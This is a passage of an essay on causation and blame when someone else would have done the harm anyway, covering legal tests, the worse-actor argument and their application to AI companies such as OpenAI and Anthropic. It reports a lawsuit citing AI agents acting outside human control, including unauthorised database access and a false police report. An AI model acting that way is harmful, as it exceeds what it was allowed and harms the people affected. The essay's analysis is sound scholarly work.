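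## Causation and blame when refusing would have changed nothing

A company may cause an outcome and deserve blame for it even if its refusal would have changed nothing. The third step of the replacement excuse denies this, holding that people are responsible only for the difference they make. Lawyers start from a similar idea, the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. A café owner who left a puddle on the floor caused a customer's broken wrist if the customer would have crossed a dry floor safely.

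The but-for test works badly when something else would have done the same damage. Suppose two careless campers light fires on opposite sides of a wood, and the fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so preventing just one would not have saved it, and by the but-for test neither camper caused the loss.

Or suppose an assassin shoots a politician while a backup stands ready to fire if the assassin doesn't. The politician would have died even if the assassin hadn't fired, so by the same test the assassin didn't kill her.

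### Two repairs

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. One camper's fire, together with the dry trees and the wind, was enough to burn down the house, but the trees and the wind alone were not. That fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the other camper's.

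The assassin's shot also passes the test, because the shot and the politician's position in the line of fire were enough to kill her. But the backup's readiness guaranteed her death whatever the assassin did, and it would be odd to say that the backup killed her without firing. Wright answers that a set of conditions is sufficient only if it completes a causal process, and the backup never fired. This is sensible, but it means that anyone applying the test needs to already know what a causal process looks like.

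The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to make such judgements exact in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Their definition of an actual cause works roughly like this:

1. List the relevant variables, with equations for how each depends on the others.
2. Check that the act and the outcome both happened.
3. Look for a way to fix some of the other variables so that the outcome depends on the act.
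4. With the act in place, check that the outcome still happens even if other variables keep the values they actually had.

If we suppose that one camper lit no fire, the house burns only if the other camper lights one, so each fire is a cause. If we hold fixed the fact that the backup did not shoot, the politician dies only if the assassin shoots, so the assassin's shot is also a cause.

The backup's readiness fails the last check. It matters only if the assassin holds his fire, and in that case, if the backup's gun stays silent as it actually did, the politician lives. (Halpern simplified the definition in 2015. In the newer version the two fires together are the cause, and each is part of it.)

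In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern added a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the act. Each camper has a degree of one-half, because someone would first have to put out the other fire. The assassin has a degree of 1, because the backup didn't shoot and so nothing has to change. The backup has a degree of 0. If a committee votes 11 to 0, each member has a degree of one-sixth, because five others would have to switch sides before that member's vote decided the outcome.

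Unlike Shapley values, which have to add up to the whole outcome, these degrees don't have to add up to 1. If a criminal uses one company's model in an attack, and four rival models could have given the same help, the company's model has a degree of 1 and the rivals' models have 0. The rivals' models would reduce the company's degree only if they were also used in the attack.

But the result depends on how much detail the analyst includes. If the analyst of the assassination includes whether the backup was ready but not whether he fired, the assassin and the backup look just like the two campers, and each gets one-half. A company could reduce its apparent responsibility in the same way, by saying only that several capable AI models were available, but not which one the attacker used.

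Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of one-tenth. An AI company that releases a dangerous model therefore can't escape blame just because the attacker chose a competitor's model.

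Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the NESS test with Shapley values to assign responsibility when outcomes depend on chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20 per cent chance of sliding on and the second a 60 per cent chance. The first car's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to stop. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, since it is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

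Mu and Najib compare what each car did with a world in which the other cars do their best to avoid the crash. Applied to AI companies, this comparison would rule out the excuse that a rival would have taken the company's place, because it doesn't depend on how likely the rivals were to race.

All of these methods identify some causes that few people would blame anyone for. The politician's decision to go outdoors passes the NESS test, and so might a chip supplier's sale to an AI company. Whether someone deserves blame for causing harm depends on what they knew, what they intended and what they could reasonably have done instead.

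### Could they have done otherwise?

Many philosophers have held that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Suppose Black wants Jones to commit a murder and can control Jones's mind, but would rather not, so he waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides for his own reasons to commit the murder, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided committing it, since Black would have made him do it if he had decided against it, but Jones seems just as blameworthy as if Black had not been there.

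David Widerker and others have asked how Black could know in time that he needed to step in. He would need an early sign of what Jones was about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined Jones's choice, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is to blame. If the sign only makes the decision likely, Jones could still have chosen differently. Alfred Mele and David Robb replied in 1998 with a case that needs no sign, because a mechanism in the person's brain produces the decision at a set moment unless the person has made it independently.

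Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases succeed, but an AI company that uses the replacement excuse is in a weaker position than Jones. Nobody would force the company to train its next model if it refused, so it can claim only that the outcome is unavoidable, not the act.

Peter van Inwagen argued in *Ability and Responsibility* (1978) that it can matter whether acting differently would have changed the outcome. Suppose you see a robbery from your window and decide not to phone the police, unaware that the telephone exchange is down. You are not responsible for the police not hearing from you, because you couldn't have reached them, but you are to blame for not trying. You also took no part in the robbery. An accomplice who held the victim down could not make the same excuse, even if another accomplice was ready to take his place.

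### When a definition leaves nobody responsible

Some recent work in computer science holds an agent responsible for a harm only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. This condition is much stricter than the one Frankfurt's opponents used. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) and several related papers attribute the underlying principle to Frankfurt, although he stated it in order to reject it.

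Jiang and Naumov illustrate the condition with two factories on a river, in an example adapted from Halpern. It takes 15 kilograms of a pollutant to kill the fish, and both factories dump everything they have:

| Factory A has | Factory B has | Responsible for the dead fish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A only |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Both |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Nobody |

In the last row, neither factory alone could have saved the fish. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap, a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible.

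The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn. If A holds back, and B sees this and dumps anyway, B is responsible. But if A dumps first, nobody is responsible under the definition, even if B then holds back and A alone kills the fish, because B could have killed them too. This is even more lenient than the replacement excuse, which requires A to show that B would have dumped.

A driver can also be responsible under this definition without being at fault. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. The uncle counts as responsible because he could have prevented the collision by driving on. The lorry driver does not, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, though most people would want to know why it was following so closely.

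Such gaps also appear in real institutions. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If both refuse and the prisoner is innocent, neither is responsible, because neither alone could have guaranteed a reprieve. Jiang and Naumov note that one could instead hold each responsible for an action that guaranteed the death. By that standard, factory A is also responsible.

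Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that responsibility gaps are hard to avoid. When everyone can see all earlier decisions, a procedure has no gap only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent can guarantee either outcome. They call such an agent a dictator. For example, if a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a three-member committee that votes by majority, the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members are not.

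No AI company is a dictator in this sense, because none could guarantee that the technology never arrives. If responsibility required that power, nobody would be responsible for a harm that several companies were each able to cause.

Jiang and Naumov address the gap in responsibility by asking who is responsible for it. Factory A could have held back, and B would then have been clearly responsible if the fish died, so A has "second-order" responsibility. With three factories, this method may need a third order, and they prove that with n agents acting in turn it never needs an order higher than n.

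The strategy test fits a race in which one company clearly moves first and leaves the others unable to prevent the harm. It is harder to apply to companies that make decisions repeatedly and partly in secret. It is more useful for designing institutions, where it shows who will have the power to stop something, than for assigning blame after a harm.

### Bringing a harm forward

The assassin could also argue that the politician would have died one day anyway. But every killing only hastens a death, so if that were an excuse, no murderer would ever be responsible for a death. The harm must be that the victim dies now instead of decades later.

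One could fix the but-for test by treating the time of an event as part of it. Without the shot, the politician would not have died at noon, so the shot counts as a cause. But by the same test, a doctor who keeps a patient alive from Monday until Tuesday causes the death on Tuesday. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out in 1987 that people usually count hastening as causing, but not delaying. If heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire until June instead of May, nobody says the rain caused the fire.

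By this reasoning, a company that makes a dangerous capability arrive a year early helps cause the harm people do with it during that year, but a regulator who delays it by a year does not cause the harm that follows its arrival.

English criminal law takes the same view of hastening. At the trial of the doctor John Bodkin Adams in 1957, the judge told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks or months was just as much murder as cutting it short by years. (The jury acquitted Adams.)

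How much a defendant owes is a separate matter. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a New Hampshire case from 1932, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed one of the company's electric wires and died of the shock. The court decided that if the fall would probably have killed him anyway, the company owed nothing except for any pain from the shock. If the fall would have left him disabled, the damages should reflect what he could have earned with that disability.

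The boy was already falling, and nobody had to do anything more for him to hit the ground. The harms that an AI company might say were coming anyway still depend on other people's choices. A competitor has to decide to release a dangerous model, and a criminal has to decide to use it. In the meantime, a hospital might fix the flaw the criminal would have used to attack it.

### How courts treat the excuse

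Courts dealt with the problem of the two fires long before philosophers formalised it. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire from a locomotive merged with another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, even though the other fire would have caused it anyway. It reasoned that otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. The court suggested that the railway might not have been liable if the other fire had started naturally or had been much larger. The third *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's more recent summary of the law, treats each of two sufficient causes as a cause of the harm, even if nobody was at fault for the other.

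California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. This usually includes the but-for test, because conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for independent causes that were each enough to cause the harm alone, like the two fires.

A firm usually can't defend a sale by arguing that another firm would have made it, because that defence relies on a wrong the other firm never committed. Britain's highest court dealt with a similar argument in *Kuwait Airways v. Iraqi Airways* (2002). Iraqi Airways had taken over Kuwait Airways' aircraft after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and it argued that the owner would have lost them anyway. Lord Nicholls answered that the likelihood of someone else wronging the owner did not reduce Iraqi Airways' liability.

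Defendants sometimes avoid liability by showing that proper conduct would have changed nothing. In *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a doctor sent away a night watchman who had unknowingly drunk arsenic in his tea. The man died, but the hospital was not liable, because no treatment would have reached him in time. The doctor had failed to rescue him but had not supplied the arsenic.

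The law is less certain if the replacement would have behaved lawfully. Suppose a criminal gets help from one company's carelessly protected AI model, but could have got the same help from a rival that had taken every reasonable precaution. A court might then find that the first company's carelessness made no difference.

Sometimes nobody can tell which company caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of the patients' daughters. About 200 companies had sold it, and Sindell couldn't show which of them had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.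 A company with 20 per cent of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award.

Market-share liability solves a problem of missing evidence. Only one company had made the pills that harmed Sindell, so her injury was not overdetermined. The rule works best for identical products, but AI models differ in their safeguards. Chat records also usually show which model somebody used. The rule might be more useful after an attack in which the criminals used one of several similar open-weight models and left no record of which one.

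### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of a Google event by one day. They say that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

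The Raines also criticise ChatGPT's design. According to their complaint, its guidelines originally required it to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The family says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

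OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used the chatbot, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

To win on the design claims, the Raines must show that the product was defective and that the defects were a substantial factor in Adam's death. That probably means persuading a jury that he would more likely than not have lived if ChatGPT had refused such conversations or directed him firmly to human help. According to the complaint, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after OpenAI had loosened the rules. This fits the family's account, but he might also have used the chatbot more because his condition was getting worse. The complaint itself quotes Adam as saying he had been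 suicidal since he was about 11.

OpenAI could also argue that Adam's suicide was his own act and broke the chain of causation. American courts have traditionally accepted this argument, with exceptions such as when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse.

The alleged rush is harder to connect to the death than the design is. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI changed the product in the meantime. To show that the rush mattered, the family needs evidence that longer testing would have revealed the danger and led OpenAI to fix it.

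The family has some evidence for the first part. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on a test of how it handled single requests about self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. The second part is more difficult, because the family also says that OpenAI dropped the refusal rule deliberately. A company that wanted that design might still have launched it after months of testing. But the family can win without proving that the rush caused the death, since the design claims under strict liability don't require proof of carelessness.

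It would not help OpenAI much here to argue that if it had waited, Google would have launched first and Adam would have confided in Google's chatbot instead. He might have lived if that chatbot had been safe, and if it had been just as dangerous, OpenAI would be relying on a wrong that Google never did to him. In any case, the comparison in the design claims is between ChatGPT and a safer ChatGPT, not with a world without OpenAI.

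No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 such cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

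OpenAI has used another defence in a Florida case about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him. This defence doesn't depend on whether another chatbot would have encouraged him.

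### What lawsuits can reach

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thinks ordinary liability can deal with the dangers AI companies warn about. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him telling the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Liability gives a company a reason to be careful if a court can trace an injury to its product and the company can afford to pay. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

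It also barely applies to acceleration itself. Launching a product before a competitor does is normally lawful, and someone who loses a job to AI two years early would struggle to show which company made the loss come sooner.

In November 2026 four advocacy groups tried a different approach, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint cites thousands of reported incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

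The groups want a court order against the companies' practices, not damages, so a judge would not have to divide past losses among the five companies. But California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, so each group still has to show that the companies' practices caused it such a loss.

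## Building AI to keep a worse developer from leading

A company may accept that it would share the blame for a harm and still argue that refusing to build the AI would make things worse, because a more careless company would take its place. This worse-actor argument goes further than the replacement excuse, which is only that refusing would do no good. If refusing would do harm, the company has a reason to go ahead, and perhaps even a duty.

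### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in bad health, has a family to support and has few job prospects. A laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons offers him a good job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who doesn't share his objection and will pursue the research far more zealously.

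Utilitarians, who judge an act by its overall consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments. He didn't think such reasons always outweigh the consequences. In a second case, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, and objected only that utilitarians make the decision look too easy.

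Jonathan Glover took the utilitarian side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, Glover held that an act that changes nothing isn't wrong, but he thought people are far too quick to claim that their acts change nothing. In his best-known example, a hundred villagers are each about to eat a hundred beans when a hundred bandits arrive. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would miss a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for taking a hundred beans, or one whole lunch.

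If George stays away, someone else will do all of his work and more, so he is not like a bandit. A researcher who joins an AI company may be more like a bandit. If the company is hiring every good researcher it can find, nobody would have done her work in her place, so it adds to the total.

Glover also looked for side effects. A political party that keeps losing votes starts to look hopeless and loses more, so a vote that can't change this year's result may still slow the decline. A chemist who refuses a weapons job may make the next candidate hesitate.

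MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turned this kind of reasoning into career advice. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. By the same logic, an engineer who takes a petrochemical job that someone else would have taken adds little or no pollution, and she can give much of her salary to charity. The people she seems to harm are no worse off, and some are better off, so they would want her to take the job if they understood the situation.

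MacAskill's boldest example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

MacAskill sets out several limits to the argument. He does not defend careers such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp. Some jobs change who gets hurt, as when a trader speculates on wheat and makes food prices less stable for the poor. He would accept such a job only if the trader doesn't intend the harm and either does less damage than her replacement would or does much more good than harm. He grants that a job like George's can violate someone's integrity, unless the person has no deep commitment against it or the commitment is based on a mistake. People may also burn out or absorb their colleagues' values, so he suggests that they announce their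 intentions publicly, or even sign a legally binding deed to give.

George and Schindler both help by doing the harmful part of the job badly. An AI company that wants to lead can't do that, because it has to be at least as good as its rivals at building powerful models. It must do good in other ways, such as through better safeguards or influence over the rules. The two cases therefore support an employee who slows or redirects dangerous work more than they support a company that has to lead.

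### The moral problem of worse actors

The philosopher Scott Wisor has examined the argument in detail. He describes a "moral problem of worse actors", which arises under these conditions:

1. An act would ordinarily be wrong for A.
2. B, who is less scrupulous, intends to do it if A does not.
3. The consequences would be much worse if B did it.
4. A can easily and reliably foresee both B's intention and the worse consequences.
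5. Only one actor can do it at any given time.

Suppose an army captain receives an order to raid a village that poses no serious threat. He expects a handful of people to die if he leads the raid. If he refuses, a reckless colleague will lead it and hundreds will die.

Wisor argues against two simple answers. An absolute deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever follows, would say that the captain must refuse and that his colleague's behaviour is irrelevant. Wisor replies that if George's refusal led to a weapon that killed hundreds of millions of people, no plausible moral theory could give those deaths no weight. An absolute consequentialist would say that the captain should choose the better outcome. Against this, Wisor describes a commander who can either massacre 1,000 innocent people or let his deputy massacre them and break one other person's finger. Wisor thinks it is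 absurd to conclude that the commander has a duty to commit the massacre himself.

In an online exchange about Anthropic, a critic said that if people were killing him and his friends because they thought someone else would do it worse, he would still ask them to stop. His opponent replied that he strongly favoured any action that made extinction less likely. The critic answered that people calculate consequences badly and do better with firm rules. He said that if an assassin offered to spare one of two victims if you killed the other, a court would still convict you of murder. The opponent thought the comparison failed because a rule against murder works only when nearly everyone follows it, and other AI companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. The critic doubted that they would, and expected that a company giving up billions of dollars for fear of extinction would alarm the public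 and its rivals' employees.

Wisor's own view lies in between. As the gap between the two outcomes grows, an act that would ordinarily be wrong becomes permissible and may become a duty, though he doesn't say how large the gap must be. But he holds that nobody can have a duty to commit the most horrendous acts. If A is unsure what B will do, A should give the argument less weight but shouldn't ignore it.

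Even a permissible act of this kind remains objectionable, in Wisor's view, and whoever does it takes on further duties:

- **Integrity.** They should act reluctantly and not make a habit of it. If George keeps accepting promotions and bigger bonuses, then moves to an even worse weapons company, he plainly doesn't take the objection seriously.
- **Expression.** They should say publicly that the act is bad, which also gives other people a standard for judging what they do next.
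- **Compensation.** They should bear a considerable share of the cost of compensating the victims.
- **Regulation.** They should do the work to the highest standard, and help to create rules that would keep worse actors out.

A developer that refuses to build AI may also have duties. A company that pulls out and lets a worse one take its place should explain why it left, and may owe something to the people its departure harms.

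Anthropic does well on expression, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about the company's own technology. Its position on compensation is narrower than Wisor's. Amodei wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, but Wisor would ask them to pay even when going ahead was the right choice. On regulation, Anthropic now asks for limits on the pace of development. Earlier, though, while California legislators were considering an AI safety bill, SB 1047, it persuaded them to remove a proposed state body that would have advised the attorney general on frontier models. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that a responsible company would have tried to improve the body instead.

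### Is there only one place to fill?

Wisor's fifth condition holds for an oil concession because while one company holds a stake, no other company can hold it. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, the Canadian company Talisman sold its stake in a Sudanese oil venture whose revenues were helping to pay for a civil war. The buyer was an Indian company that was less responsive to such pressure.

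Arms sales are often different, because each new dealer can add to the number of weapons in a war zone. Wisor excludes cases in which harms add up like this. The worse-actor argument works only if doing the act prevents someone else from doing it.

AI companies usually resemble the arms dealers. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, OpenAI kept its place in the market, and the two companies now compete fiercely. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) describes them as also racing each other to the stock market. A second company means more models for criminals to misuse, more orders for chips and more pressure on everyone to hurry. For harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, a careful newcomer adds a smaller danger to the existing one, unless it takes customers from less careful companies or improves their behaviour.

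Only one company can be the first to build superintelligence. If that company largely determines how the transition goes, a careful company that gets there first keeps a worse one from having that influence. The argument for founding an AI company to keep a worse developer from leading therefore depends on how much being first matters.

### How much acceleration a careful newcomer can justify

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe depends only on which company is first. The existing companies carry a 30 per cent risk. A careful newcomer would carry a 15 per cent risk, and would take 20 per cent of the chance of being first away from them. Then

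total risk = 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30% = 27%

The newcomer saves 3 percentage points. But it also speeds up AI, which costs the world some preparation. It does more good than harm as long as the acceleration is less than

share taken × (rivals' risk − newcomer's risk) ÷ risk added per month or year of acceleration

If each year of lost preparation adds 1 point of risk, the newcomer can bring AI forward by up to three years before it does net harm. If each month adds 1 point, the limit is three months.

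Whether founding Anthropic was worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm comes from losing time. By one disputed estimate, the company brought advanced AI three to five months closer. If each lost year does 1 point of harm, that acceleration would do less than half a point, and founding the company would clearly have been worthwhile. If each lost month does 1 point of harm, it would do 3 to 5 points, and the company's benefits would at best equal the harm.

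The saving also depends on how the companies affect each other:

| What happens | Total risk | Points saved | Break-even at 1 point a year | Break-even at 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's risk changes | 27% | 3 | 3 years | 3 months |
| Competition raises the newcomer's risk to 25% | 29% | 1 | 1 year | 1 month |
| Competition raises the rivals' risk to 33% | 29.4% | 0.6 | 7 months | 18 days |
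| The rivals copy its safeguards and fall to 27% | 24.6% | 5.4 | 5.4 years | 5.4 months |

The rivals still have an 80 per cent chance of being first, so a one-point change in their risk matters four times as much as a one-point change in the newcomer's. A company in this position should care more about whether it starts a race to the top or to the bottom on safety than about how safe its own models are.

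The baseline should also include what the founders of a careful company would have done if they hadn't started it. They might have made their old employer safer. If their staying would have cut the existing companies' risk from 30 to 27 per cent, leaving to start the new company did not reduce the risk any further.

The largest assumption is that the danger ends once one company has built AGI. A participant in the online exchange pointed out that other companies won't stop trying to build AGI just because Anthropic already has. The reply was that the first company may still shape how people use the technology and which rules governments write. If it doesn't, and each company that builds AGI adds an independent risk, the careful company makes things worse even if it wins. The world would then face both its 15 per cent risk and the rivals' 30 per cent risk, for a combined risk of 40.5 per cent.

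### Deciding whether to work there

An employee's decision can resemble George's more closely than a company's does, because usually only one person holds a particular job. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future and says Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in this. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

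He also doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence. He writes that the only viable justification is the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He adds that people can misuse this justification, for instance when they really just want to be involved.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, mainly because it can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying frontier models and sharing evidence of danger. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on this. He says an employee by default strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one needs to do work that pushes it in a better direction, as he thinks some safety researchers do.

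He also considers the objection that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and that Anthropic should act as it wants them all to act. He replies that some developers intend to keep going whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't match Anthropic's restraint. Still, he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would do so.

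One critic said Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and complained that he had ignored the option of working against the companies, perhaps by lobbying for an international treaty. Someone else answered that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. But the critic is right that joining Anthropic and leaving the field aren't the only choices. The employee should compare the job with the best alternative, as MacAskill's method requires. Carlsmith says most of his own doubt is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he doesn't explain his thinking about those alternatives.

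Another reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company, since he might lose a lot of money if his work suggested further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had acknowledged that danger and said he would try to keep his finances comfortable enough to leave. He had also arranged to write freely about AI, though Anthropic must approve anything he writes about his work there.

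Saunders had already faced a similar decision at OpenAI, where he spent three years preparing for AI systems smarter than people. His *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes rules for anyone who does something harmful because they think the world is better off if they win. Under these rules, they should seriously try diplomacy and other alternatives first. They should compare the danger of racing with the danger of the rival winning, keep checking how close the rival really is, and write down in advance when they would stop. They should also seek approval from people without money or power at stake, and leave if they can't uphold their own principles.

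Saunders wants benefits to exceed risks by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, because the calculation may be wrong. With a tenfold margin, the newcomer in the break-even example that lowers risk by 3 points could add only 0.3 points through acceleration. It could then bring AI forward by less than four months if each year of acceleration adds 1 point of risk, or by about nine days if each month does.

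He resigned after concluding that OpenAI was ignoring his proposals. Under the company's agreements, departing employees could lose valuable shares if they criticised it. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo those agreements. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements. A person who signs such an agreement can't carry out the duty Wisor describes, to speak publicly about what is wrong with the work.

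Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, before he owned any of its shares, and his resignation drew worldwide attention in September 2026. He objected to the worse-actor argument itself. In a post quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly" and so feel they must build the technology themselves. He urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down.

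Some colleagues largely agreed with Coxon's description. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was speaking for himself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed about the danger and said that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. People who agree on how great the danger is can therefore still disagree about whether it is a reason to leave or to stay.

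Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). If he is right, some of them overestimate how bad or how close the worse actor is, and either error makes the argument for keeping that actor from leading look stronger than it is.

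### When the worse actor drops out

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build one, and he left. His departure made little difference to the project, which tested a bomb the following July. But it follows from Wisor's account that he was right to leave, because the danger that had outweighed the objection to building such a weapon was gone.

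Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He later recalled that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some feared for their careers, and some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Saving lives was a serious reason, but it was different from the fear that had brought many of them to the project.

The Germans largely gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, more than two years before the Allies had good evidence of it. Saunders calls this kind of mistake racing your own shadow. He thinks anyone who uses competition with China to justify building AI faster should track what China is actually building and ask whether a follower that has relied on copying could ever take the lead.

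It is harder to tell when the worse actor in AI has dropped out, because several developers could be that actor. In 2015 Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first, and they helped found OpenAI that year. Six years later, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more responsibly. Someone who wants to keep building can nearly always find another company or country to fear. To guard against this, a developer could name in advance the rivals it considers worse and say what evidence would change its mind.

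Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a significant lead partly does this, but it depends only on how far behind its rivals are. Saunders's conditions for stopping also include a change in the rivals. If the rivals became as careful as Anthropic, the worse-actor argument would no longer apply, however close the race was. In the break-even example, once the rivals' risk had fallen to 15 per cent, it wouldn't matter which company came first, and bringing AI forward by even a month would do net harm.

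## How people use and judge the excuse that someone else would do it

In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia with a version of the worse-actor argument, telling Parliament that if Britain stopped, other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly take its place. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron as its chief financial officer, said of his own part that "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Both men may have been right about being replaced. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites both remarks.

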